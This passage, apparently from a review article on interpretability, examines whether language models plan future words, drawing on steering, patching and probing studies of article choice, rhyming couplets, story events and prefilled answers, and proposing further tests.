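To steer from "eye" to "heart", they averaged a model's hidden states over 13 questions about hearts and subtracted the average over 13 questions about eyes. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to one hidden state near the end of a new question about eyes. For each model and pair, they tried the last word, the question mark and the line break after it, and kept the position and layer that worked best. The best position was usually the last word, but it was the question mark for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions, and for one Qwen model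 on questions that suggested a particular noun.

In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that takes "a" made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering towards a noun that takes "an" did the reverse. The nouns were harder to change. When a question clearly suggested one noun, steering towards another produced that second noun much less often than a question about it did. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", where either "elephant" or "whale" is a correct answer.

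A weakness of this design is that the two nouns in a pair always take different articles, so the difference between the averages may include information about the article itself. Adding that difference could change "an" to "a" directly, without changing the planned noun. Testers could check this with pairs that share an article, such as "eye" and "ear". Steering from "eye" to "ear" should change the noun and leave "an" in place.

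Maar and colleagues addressed the problem in a smaller experiment with "is" and "are" on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. One prompt said that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, asked how many were left, and began the answer with "Now there". The model normally continued with "are 3". When the researchers steered it at the question mark towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. If the steering had affected only the verb, the model could only have written "1" in reaction to "is". But when the researchers typed "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have carried some information about the number.

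But that result was unusual. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. In the other direction, it changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. Steering can therefore change a verb without changing the word it should agree with, and a sceptic would suspect the same of the articles. There were only ten test questions for each answer, so a single responsive prompt could account for most of an average.

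### Reading the next word where the model chooses the article

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) examined the sound that determines whether the article is "a" or "an". These two words are allomorphs, which are different forms of the same unit of language. The main experiments used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

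Kim and Lee first looked for the sound in the vectors a model uses to represent tokens. They trained a classifier to separate words that begin with a vowel sound from words that begin with a consonant sound, using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". Across the three models, it then correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", so the vectors must carry information about sound as well as spelling. Nearly all of this information lay along a single direction.

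Kim and Lee next asked whether the word after the article can be read from the hidden state that produces the article. They trained a linear map from this hidden state to the one at the next position, where the model predicts that word. In the late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time, well above the rate for randomly chosen positions. Kim and Lee kept only passages in which the model's first choice was correct for both the article and the next word, so the 90% figure applies to predictable text.

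Finally, they ran the map in reverse to find the direction that corresponds to the sound of the coming word, and changed the hidden state only along that direction. At the best layer, this switched the article in 84 to 90% of cases. The same method worked on other models:

| Model | Next word in top five | Same measure at random positions | Forms switched by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
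| Lucie 7B, French | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Minerva 7B, Italian | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

The French test contrasted "le" or "la" with "l'", and the Italian test "un" with "uno".

Kim and Lee conclude that the model forecasts the next word and uses the forecast's sound to choose the article. But in the passages they used, the article and the first sound of the next word almost always agree, so the map could instead have learned that a state about to produce "an" leads to a word that begins with a vowel. Used in reverse, the map would then point towards "an" itself, and steering would change the article directly. Testers could rule this out by replacing the forecast of one noun with a forecast of another and checking that both the article and the noun change.

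### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

A model may store "an accountant" as one phrase, much as people presumably say "how do you do" without planning each word. Hanna and Ameisen reply to this objection that models also plan in "there is 1 dog". This is only partly persuasive, because a model could also have stored "is 1", a common pair. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied "is" where the correct answer was a larger number, the 14B model tended to write "1". A stored pair would have this effect, but so would a general sensitivity to grammar.

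Other results are stronger evidence against stored phrases. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun in 30 to 40% of cases, producing phrases like "a accountant", which they are unlikely to have stored as a unit. And when planning features made models write a noun in the children's stories, "a" or "an" seldom came before it. If the models had stored the article and noun as one unit, the two should usually have appeared together.

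Kim and Lee's experiment with invented words rules out the simplest version of the objection. They made vectors for 500 such words, varying only how strongly each vector pointed towards a vowel sound, and put each word in a Chinese sentence for the models to translate into English. The models almost always wrote "a" before words near the consonant end of the range and mostly wrote "an" before those near the vowel end. The models could not have stored phrases containing these words, because they had never seen them. However, the invented word was already in the prompt, so the experiment shows that models have a general rule for articles, but not that they apply it to a word they have yet to choose.

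A further test, which nobody appears to have run, would put an adjective between the article and the noun. If a prompt calls for "a certified accountant", a model that has stored "an accountant" should be more likely to write "an", while a model that prepares only for the next word should write "a". If the choice of adjective depended on the noun, the model would also have to look two words ahead to choose the article.

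### When commitment and summing disagree

In most of the items above, one noun is much more likely than the others, so a model that commits to that noun will choose the same article as a model that weighs all the possible nouns. To tell the two apart, testers need items in which the most likely noun takes one article but nouns that take the other article have most of the total probability. No published study appears to have used such items, so this test is a proposal.

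Suppose that a model considers three nouns for someone who handles financial records, with these invented probabilities:

| Noun | Probability | Article |
|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.40 | an |
| bookkeeper | 0.35 | a |
| clerk | 0.25 | a |

A model that commits to the most likely noun, "accountant", writes "an". A model that sums over the nouns assigns a probability of 0.40 to "an" and 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 to "a", so it writes "a" under greedy decoding.

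It is better to read the two probabilities than to record only the article, because commitment is a matter of degree. One way to represent partial commitment is to raise each noun's probability to a power $k$ before summing:

$$P(\text{an}) = \frac{0.40^k}{0.40^k + 0.35^k + 0.25^k}$$

At $k = 1$ this is plain summing, and as $k$ grows it approaches full commitment to "accountant".

| $k$ | Probability of "an" | Article under greedy decoding |
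|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | a |
| 2 | 0.46 | a |
| 3 | 0.52 | an |
| 10 | 0.79 | an |

A model with $k = 2$ already leans towards its favourite noun, but a tester who looked only at the article would count it as summing. (Summing doesn't rule out planning, since the model may represent all three nouns and let each one influence the article.)

The noun probabilities are hard to estimate without an article. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) ran each prompt once with "a" and once with "an", then averaged the results, weighted by how common each article is in English. That was reasonable for its purpose, but it would invalidate this test. If "an" made up 15% of the articles, "accountant" would get a probability of 0.15 and "bookkeeper" about 0.50, so the most likely noun would no longer be the one that takes "an". Using the model's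 own article probabilities as weights would be circular, because the test is about how the model produces them.

Testers could instead use wordings that need neither "a" nor "an". "The person who handles our financial records is the" can be followed by any of the three nouns, and "People who handle financial records are" can be followed by their plurals. If several such wordings give different estimates of the most likely noun, the item is unsuitable.

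Some nouns take more than one token, so testers multiply the token probabilities to get the probability of the whole word. If "book" has a probability of 0.05 and "keeper" follows it with a probability of 0.70, "bookkeeper" has a probability of 0.035. Adding 0.040 for "accountant" and 0.025 for "clerk" gives a total of 0.100, and dividing each word's probability by this total gives the figures in the first table. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored answers this way to find when Qwen3-4B settled on a yes-or-no verdict. On average, its preference became stable 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, depending on the task. They warn that such scores depend on the exact wordings researchers include.

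In the example, the three nouns account for only a tenth of the total probability. If many of the other continuations were words like "auditor" or "administrator", summing would also favour "an", and the item would no longer distinguish the two mechanisms. Adjectives cause the same problem, because "experienced bookkeeper" takes "an" even though "bookkeeper" takes "a". Testers should choose prompts for which a short list of nouns covers nearly all the continuations, and include completed examples without adjectives.

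A general preference for "a" could also make a committed model look as if it were summing. To correct for this, testers can add mirror-image items. For someone who works on films, the probabilities might be 0.40 for "director", 0.35 for "actor" and 0.25 for "editor". Now commitment leads to "a" and summing to "an". For each item, testers calculate

$$L = \log \frac{P(\text{an})}{P(\text{a})}.$$

With plain summing, $L$ is −0.41 for the accountant item and +0.41 for the director item, so the first minus the second is about −0.81. A bias towards "a" that lowers both values equally doesn't change this difference. The difference rises above zero only if the model gives enough extra weight to its most probable noun.

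Even a clear result would not show whether the model had represented other nouns. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that a choice does not reveal which alternatives a system represented. Finding "bookkeeper" with a probe in the hidden states of a model that goes on to write "an accountant" might not settle this either. Sion describes an experiment in which identifying the chosen option could be enough to work out the unchosen one. Similarly, if every item had the same two nouns, a probe could predict "bookkeeper" from the model's representation of "accountant" alone. Testers should therefore vary the alternatives while keeping the most likely noun fixed.

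Next-token training gives some reason to expect summing. If the three probabilities match the training text, a model that gives "an" a probability of 0.40 has an average loss of 0.67 on the article, compared with 1.42 for a model that has nearly committed to "accountant" and gives "an" a probability of 0.90. Training on the model's own responses doesn't penalise commitment in this way, since any of the three nouns may earn the reward as long as the article fits. Testers could give the same items to a base model and to a version trained further on its own responses, and check whether the second favours its most probable noun more strongly.

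## Tests over a whole line of verse

A model that writes "an" before "accountant" has prepared for a word only one token away. Rhyming couplets can test for preparation over a longer distance. Their two lines end in the same sound, so if the first ends in "fright", the second should end in a word like "night" or "light". The model therefore has enough information before it starts the second line to work out the sound and place of the last word. *Where's the Plan?* examined couplets in which the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break.

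The rhyme scheme constrains only the last word of a couplet's second line, so the words before it can show whether the writer prepared for the rhyme. A poet who intends to end on "light" can lead up to it with "bathed in golden", while one who thinks of the rhyme only at the last word has to fit it to the words already written. Testers can check the rhymes automatically with a pronouncing dictionary, and they can use newly written first lines so that the couplet is unlikely to be in the model's training data.

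A model can find a rhyme by looking back at the first line instead of planning ahead, so the tests below examine the words before the rhyme or change the model's hidden states.

### The carrot and the rabbit

In the "rabbit" and "habit" experiment mentioned earlier, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025 gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features to see which concepts the model was representing. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break after "grab it", though neither word was in the prompt.

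When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" much more often. The change began well before the last word. "A powerful", which suits "habit", replaced "like a starving", which leads naturally to an animal. The features therefore affected both the ending and the words leading up to it, as forward and backward planning require.

The researchers also injected words unrelated to the poem. They took a feature for "green" from another poem and activated it at one position at a time while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a word there made the line end in that word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The injected feature overrode the rhyme with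 "light", but the model still wrote a line that suited the new word.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either the transcoder missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. Jacopin also points out that they gave no figure for how strongly they steered the model, and that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the whole experiment because both the model and the transcoder are proprietary.

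### The regeneration test

Maar and colleagues designed a simpler test that works on open models and needs no transcoder. It checks whether the words of a line still lead to the rhyme once the reason for the rhyme is gone.

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, which are sets of words that rhyme with one another, such as "king" and "ring". This gave 1,050 lines. The researchers set aside 20 per family for testing and used the other 85 to compute steering vectors.
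2. The model under test completed each test line 50 times, which gave 1,000 couplets per family.
3. The researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second.
4. The model wrote a new last word, and the researchers counted how often it belonged to the original rhyme family.
5. They compared this rate with chance, which they estimated from how often the new word belonged to one of the other families.

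One of the paper's examples begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma2 9B tended to continue with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The test cuts this couplet to "And stood for years, enduring every", and the model passes if it adds a word that rhymes with "brick". The remaining words don't suggest such a rhyme, and "storm" would make more sense. Another attempt by the same model ended in "a testament to stick", and both endings look like rhymes that the model found late.

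The researchers then steered the model towards words that rhyme with "rain". After "enduring", it now preferred "sun and rain". Most readers shown only "enduring sun and" would guess "rain", so this line would probably pass the test.

Some rhymes are more common than others, so a test of a single rhyme family should estimate chance from how often that family's words complete lines written for other rhymes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of the lines written to rhyme with "night" are completed with an "-ight" word. If "-ight" words also complete 9% of the lines written for other rhymes, the real gain is only 3 percentage points. Using the average chance rate across rhyme families, say 2%, would overstate the gain as 10 points. Averaged over all ten families, the two ways of estimating chance give the same result, since each family serves equally often as the target and as an alternative.

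A line's topic could also lead the model back to the rhyming word. In another of the paper's couplets, the first line ends in "a bird's wing" and the second in "where true joy will sing". The model might produce "sing" again because the line is about birds, even if it never prepared for a rhyme.

The steered version of the test deals with much of this problem. Maar and colleagues steered each model from one rhyme family to another, using the same method as for nouns such as "eye" and "heart". They added the steering vector at either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line. After the line about the bird's wing, steering towards "-ight" produced "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the last word as before, and counted how often the model completed the line with an "-ight" word without steering.

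The topic of the first line can't explain a return to "light", because the first line was the same as before. But the steering vector might carry meaning as well as sound, since poems that rhyme on "-ight" are often about light or night. The researchers reduced this risk by replacing training lines when too many in a family ended in the same word. Testers could reduce it further by leaving "light" and "night" out of the training lines and scoring only other words in the family.

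### Results in 23 models

Maar and colleagues ran the test on the same 23 open models they used in their experiments with articles. Every model returned to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Larger models generally rhymed better than smaller ones, and models with further training did better than those with only next-token training. When steered toward a new rhyme, most models produced it about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The steered lines also led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to theirs. The researchers conclude that all 23 models plan, although the small ones do so more weakly.

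They also looked for the parts of Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme into the new line. Attention heads are parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions. The researchers steered the model at the line break and recorded the output of two heads, in layers 30 and 31. They then ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with the recorded ones.

To measure the effect, they subtracted the score of the first token of the original continuation from the score of the first token of the steered one. For the brick couplet, the difference was −2.60 without steering and 5.48 with it. With only the two heads changed, it was 4.61. The heads therefore accounted for

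$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.60)}{5.48 - (-2.60)} = 0.89$$

of the steering effect. The paper gives four such examples.

| First line ends in | Original continuation | Steered continuation | No steering | Steering | Two heads only | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | every trick | sun and rain | −2.60 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| pain | in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| wing | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | −14.50 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
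| height | day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

In the "height" couplet, the two heads accounted for 66% of the effect, but the original continuation remained more likely. The researchers chose positions where steering had a large effect, so the shares may not be typical. Both heads drew on the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they mattered at only a few positions, usually towards the end of the second line.

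Steering towards a particular word was harder than steering towards a rhyme. After a first line ending in "tight", the researchers tried to make the models end the second line with "light" rather than "night", or the reverse. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. These models may mostly represent the rhyme sound in advance, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for individual words.

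### A different result with Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion with the Qwen-3 models. They had the 32B model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, such as war, friendship and the weather, and recorded each model's most likely second line. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words with matching vowels, such as "craze" and "page", counted as rhymes. It followed "Two hearts entwined where vows take root" with "A love that grows in tender fruit". The 0.6B model followed the same line with "And where the stars are born, they sing", which does not rhyme.

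In the larger models, most of the computation for the rhyme seemed to happen late in the line. Features that respond near the end of a line of verse became active partway through the second line. They caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and copy features for the rhyming sound from there. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the near-end features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some lines contained several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Weakening the same features reduced the larger models' accuracy to below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

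Hanna and Ameisen then steered the models towards a new rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added the features from a couplet with a different rhyme, at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models ended the next line on the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. This is evidence of forward planning, because a change made before the line began affected its last word.

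A test for backward planning removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line. The model, still steered towards the new rhyme, then finished both lines. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the original. It did so about equally often after both. In the larger models, steering had changed the words in the middle of the line more than random sampling did, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

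Hanna and Ameisen also had the model finish the original and steered lines without steering. It produced the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original lines and nearly 60% after the steered ones. The higher figure is inflated because they had kept only couplets that the model had rhymed correctly, so the gap may overstate how much better the original lines suited the original rhyme.

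Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the Qwen-3 models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets, though the results for the 8B and 14B models leaned slightly towards it. In a minority of couplets, the 14B model also had an active feature for a specific word shortly before it wrote that word, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that this is an early form of planning that covers a short phrase. They suggest that backward planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model must learn a separate way to prepare for each kind of ending, and it may do so only after it has used up simpler ways to improve its predictions.

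### How the two studies differ

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, 1B to 32B | Qwen-3 only, steered at 0.6B to 14B |
| Second lines | 50 random samples per first line | The single most likely line |
| Steering | Difference between average hidden states | Transcoder features for the sounds of the rhyme |
| Situation when the model supplies the last word | First line deleted, no steering | First line present, steering still on |
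| Comparison | Chance | The original line |

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because Maar and colleagues also found above-chance regeneration in Qwen3 models. The steering methods may matter more. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so their steering probably changed only part of the model's representation of the rhyme. Maar and colleagues changed everything that differed on average between two rhyme families, which may have included more than the rhyme.

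The tests also measure different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the words of a steered line raise the chance of the new rhyme from 3% to 15% when the model is given nothing else. The regeneration test would detect this easily. In Hanna and Ameisen's version, steering already brings the new rhyme to about 40% after either line, so a small extra effect from the words might not be visible. Their test is harder to pass, but it is closer to how the model normally writes, with a strong push towards the rhyme until the end.

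A model can also pass the regeneration test with very little planning, because the test removes only one word. It could write "And stood for years" with no ending planned, start planning at "enduring", and still pass by writing "sun and rain". This is consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's results on short phrases and with the two heads in Gemma2 9B that mattered mainly near the end of the line. The two sets of results may therefore reflect much the same behaviour.

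An experiment could test whether the steering or the measure causes the disagreement. Testers would use the same models and first lines throughout, steer with both methods, and adjust the strengths until both methods produced the new rhyme equally often. They would then score every line with both measures.

Testers should also cut more than one word from the end, delete the first line, and let the model finish what remains. The table shows invented results for this test.

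| Words cut | New rhyme after the steered line | New rhyme after the original line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 4% |
| 2 | 13% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 4% |
| 4 | 4% | 4% |

In this example, the steered line leads to the new rhyme only if the model is given all but the last one or two words. The model has prepared a short phrase, so both studies would be partly right. If the gap were still large after four cuts, the rhyme must have shaped the line from early on. No published study appears to have run this experiment.

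### Planning and improvising in a small model

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No component of its hidden states passed their test for planning at any point in the line. The components that promoted "habit" affected its output only just before it wrote the word. The model seemed to combine cues about sound, such as the "et" in "grab it", with cues about compulsion from "had to". A model can therefore improvise a line that ends in a fitting rhyme, even when another model plans for the same prompt.

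The same model did plan in some computer programs. The researchers analysed 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. One was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the second item has the number 1. When the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list, several tokens before the "1", a component that promoted "1" was already active. After the researchers weakened this component, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The "1" never appeared, and the program failed its test.

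Nainani and colleagues also compared this model with a version trained only to predict the next token. That version reliably solved the tasks on which the fully trained model improvised, but did worse on those that involved planning. It still showed some planning, so the researchers think further training improves an existing ability.

### Where the model holds the rhyme

If a model plans the coming line, it might hold the plan at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. *Where's the Plan?* looked for a plan there using patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from a different text. For example, the researchers ran a model on a line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They then put a hidden state from the "fear" version into the "fright" version. In one case the model continued with "and hoped that someone would appear", although its input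 still contained "fright".

The table shows how often the model took the other rhyme when the researchers replaced the hidden states at one position in every layer. Each figure comes from five pairs of lines, with 20 samples per pair.

| Model | Last word of the first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
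| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the line break. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the state at the last word, but from around layer 30 it depended on the state at the line break. Replacing the line-break state in the most effective layer changed the rhyme in 63% of samples. The researchers traced most of this effect to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. Changing only the information these heads copy changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, or 90% of the full effect. The test used only five pairs, so these rates are rough.

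In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could also predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, but the models made almost no use of that information there.

These results limit what last-word steering can show. The state at "fright" represents a word already in the text, and the model may not use it until late in the next line. Steering at that position is similar to replacing "fright" with "fear" in the prompt, and would change the rhyme even in a model that selected the rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. Most of Maar and colleagues' steering results come from this position, so their case for planning depends mainly on the regeneration test. They also steered effectively at the line break in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, but the state there may hold only a copy of the last word's sound. The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Haiku are stronger evidence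 of planning because they represented words the model had not yet written.

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, steering towards "around" at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. But the typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended in the poem's own rhyme.

These steering experiments might have failed because the open transcoders lacked the right features, so Jacopin also tried patching, which doesn't rely on transcoder features. Replacing the whole state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The difference could be chance. Jacopin concludes that the Haiku result may not extend to models this small, not that it is refuted. The experiments also didn't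 change the state at the last word of the first line, where most models in *Where's the Plan?* hold the rhyme.

Jacopin raises another problem with comparing models. Maar and colleagues multiplied every steering vector by 1.5, but the vectors had very different lengths, from 4.0 in a 1B Llama model to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier may therefore steer one model much more strongly than another.

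All the models in these experiments except Claude 3.5 Haiku are open and have at most 70 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

### From verse to prose

Prose rarely fixes a later word in advance, so an experimenter has to supply the target word. Hanna and Ameisen took features for specific words from the couplet experiments and boosted them while Qwen-3 models continued simple children's stories. Boosting a "night" feature led one model to write that a girl saw a cat "in the night", and boosting a "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream". The researchers counted a continuation as a success only if it contained the target word, made sense and had changed before that word to suit it. Larger models did better, but even the 14B model succeeded in only about 10% of cases.

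Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked further ahead by counting events instead of words. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Another language model marked 23,355 events in the stories and recorded whether each changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The researchers then used probes at the end of each event to predict the types of later events. In all four models, the probes predicted events at least four ahead more accurately than was possible from the overall frequency of each type alone.

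The text alone also contains hints about what will happen. A reader who knows that two friends have quarrelled can guess that a reconciliation may follow, without knowing the writer's plans. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on numerical summaries of the story so far. The probes of the model's hidden states clearly beat these predictors only for the next event, not for later ones.

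The researchers also steered two of the models towards events that change relationships. Strong steering changed the share of such events in stories by OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, but made some of the writing worse. Steering didn't work in Gemma, even though Gemma's probes were the most accurate of the four. The researchers steered at every token, so they could have influenced each event as the model wrote it. To test for a plan, they would have to steer only once, before an event begins, then check whether the story still leads up to the new event.

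## Tests that change or withhold the model's own output

Lashley pointed out that people keep moving when they lose sensory feedback, and that some sequences run too fast for feedback to guide them. A language model's only feedback is the text it has written. Testers can't remove this text, because it is also the model's memory, but they can replace some of the words and see whether the model still reaches the ending it would otherwise have reached. To imitate a sequence that is too fast for feedback, they need a model that produces several tokens before it can read any of them.

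### Replacing a word midway

No published study appears to have run the word-replacement test in the form described here, so it is a proposal. Suppose a model has to write one sentence about an old fisherman's evening, and begins "Every evening he put on his coat". Testers would then take these steps:

1. Sample 200 endings from this opening and record the last word of each.
2. Replace "coat" with a word that barely changes the meaning, such as "jacket", and sample 200 more.
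3. As a control, replace "coat" with a word that does change the meaning, such as "pyjamas", and sample again.
4. Compare the three sets of last words.

The table gives invented counts.

| Last word | "coat" | "jacket" | "pyjamas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 120 | 112 | 14 |
| pub | 40 | 44 | 6 |
| boat | 30 | 32 | 10 |
| any other word | 10 | 12 | 170 |

A simple measure of the difference between two sets is

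$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of ending $i$ in each set. $D$ is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no endings in common. For "jacket", the counts differ by 8, 4, 2 and 2, so $D$ is 16/400 = 0.04. Two batches of 200 from the same opening would differ by about 0.06 on average, so the neutral swap had no visible effect. For "pyjamas", $D$ is 0.80, which confirms that the model takes account of the replaced word and that the measure can detect a change.

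The control has a flaw if "pyjamas" is also a much less likely word than "jacket", because an unlikely word can affect the ending whatever it means. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, added single tokens of varying probability to a text and measured the entropy of the model's next prediction, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. If $H$ is the entropy before the added token, $H'$ the entropy after it, and $S$ the token's surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), their results roughly fit

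$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

The slope $a$ was positive, so surprising tokens made the model less certain of what came next. Testers should therefore add a third swap, to a word that is as unlikely as "pyjamas" but doesn't change the meaning, perhaps "anorak".

### Why the result is hard to interpret

If the model still ends at the harbour after the swap, it may have planned that ending. The swap doesn't change the hidden states for the request and the words before "coat", because a model's layers never use later positions, so a plan in those states would survive. But the request mentions a fisherman, which makes "harbour" likely even if the model has not selected an ending.

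Testers can measure how often the request alone leads to a given ending by sampling whole sentences from it. If 58% of them end in "harbour", then 56% after a word swap in the opening is no evidence of a plan. An ending that the request rarely produces would be more informative. Suppose 2% of sentences end in "lighthouse", but one opening raises this to 70%, and a neutral word swap in that opening leaves it at 65%. The request alone can't explain the 65%, but the unchanged words in the opening still could.

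If the model doesn't return to its original ending, the result is no easier to interpret. A person who plans to walk to the harbour will drop the plan on noticing that they are in pyjamas, and a model that plans well should also adapt. Its plan may also have been broader than the last word. If the endings shift from "harbour" to "boat", the model may have kept a plan to end the sentence with something related to the sea.

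### Putting the wrong answer in the model's mouth

The closest published experiment, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), replaces much more than one word. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept only those that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

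When the researchers inserted reasoning against Claude Opus 4.5's preference, the model moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. In one example, the inserted text praised the budgets and polish of blockbuster games. The model continued praising them, then added that it would lean towards indie games.

The researchers also inserted text that agreed with the model's preference. In all eight models, the odds of moving away from the inserted position were at least 6.5 times higher when the text opposed the preference than when it agreed, so the models were not just rejecting any inserted text. But a stable preference is by definition the answer the question favours, so a model could return to it by working out its answer again from the question. The experiment shows that models can recover from words they would not have written, but it doesn't show that they had stored an ending.

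Recovering from an insertion is also different from noticing it. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text. When the insertion was the start of the answer, the model flagged it but still followed it in 28% of cases, and returned to its preference without flagging it in 12%. Counting only the flagged cases would therefore give the wrong rate of return.

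### Choosing a topic before the first word

G. and Lindsey looked for a choice the model makes before it writes anything. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For all eight requests, a model trained further after next-token prediction chose the same topic far more often than its base version did. By the earlier definition, the further-trained model is more committed to a topic, but over a short distance, because the topic usually appears within a few words.

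They then forced the answer to begin with a particular topic, for example "Haggis is", after either the open request or a request to describe haggis. In the further-trained model, the entropy of the rest of the answer was higher after the open request than after the haggis request, as if the opening had conflicted with a choice already made. In the base model, it was lower after the open request. If the further-trained model's result arose only because an open request leaves more to say, the base model should have shown the same pattern.

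This result complicates the word-replacement test. If a swap conflicts with the model's plan, the conflict may make the endings more varied. A tester might then take the variety as evidence that there was no plan, when it could be a sign of one.

### False first steps

A swap may also matter more at the start of a text than later. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* is the source of the earlier finding that tokens become easier to predict as a model's own output accumulates. The researchers asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to guess the heights of random people in the UK. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses under greedy decoding, each starting from a different height.

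The researchers fitted linear predictors from the hidden states to later guesses. They scored each predictor by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y$ is the model's actual guess, $\hat{y}$ the predicted one and $\bar{y}$ the average. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. To follow changes over the sequence, they took the hidden state at each comma and predicted the number eight tokens later, which was the third guess after the comma. This is the score that rose in both models.

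Each predictor learned from only 69 sequences, while a hidden state contains about 4,000 numbers, so some of the high scores may reflect overfitting. Greedy decoding also removes the random sampling that would make later guesses harder to predict.

The "false first steps" come from a second experiment. The models saw 64 numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 and had to continue the sequence. Their first numbers were often too low, and the error faded as they wrote more. The researchers then showed each model only the 64 numbers it had written and asked it to continue again. The table shows the average first number from the Llama model.

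| True mean | After numbers from the distribution | After the model's own numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.70 | 49.24 |
| 30 | 29.41 | 33.68 |
| 10 | −1.91 | 9.39 |
| 0 | −9.63 | −2.71 |
| −10 | −14.53 | −14.28 |
| −30 | −31.84 | −34.29 |
| −50 | −47.67 | −49.84 |

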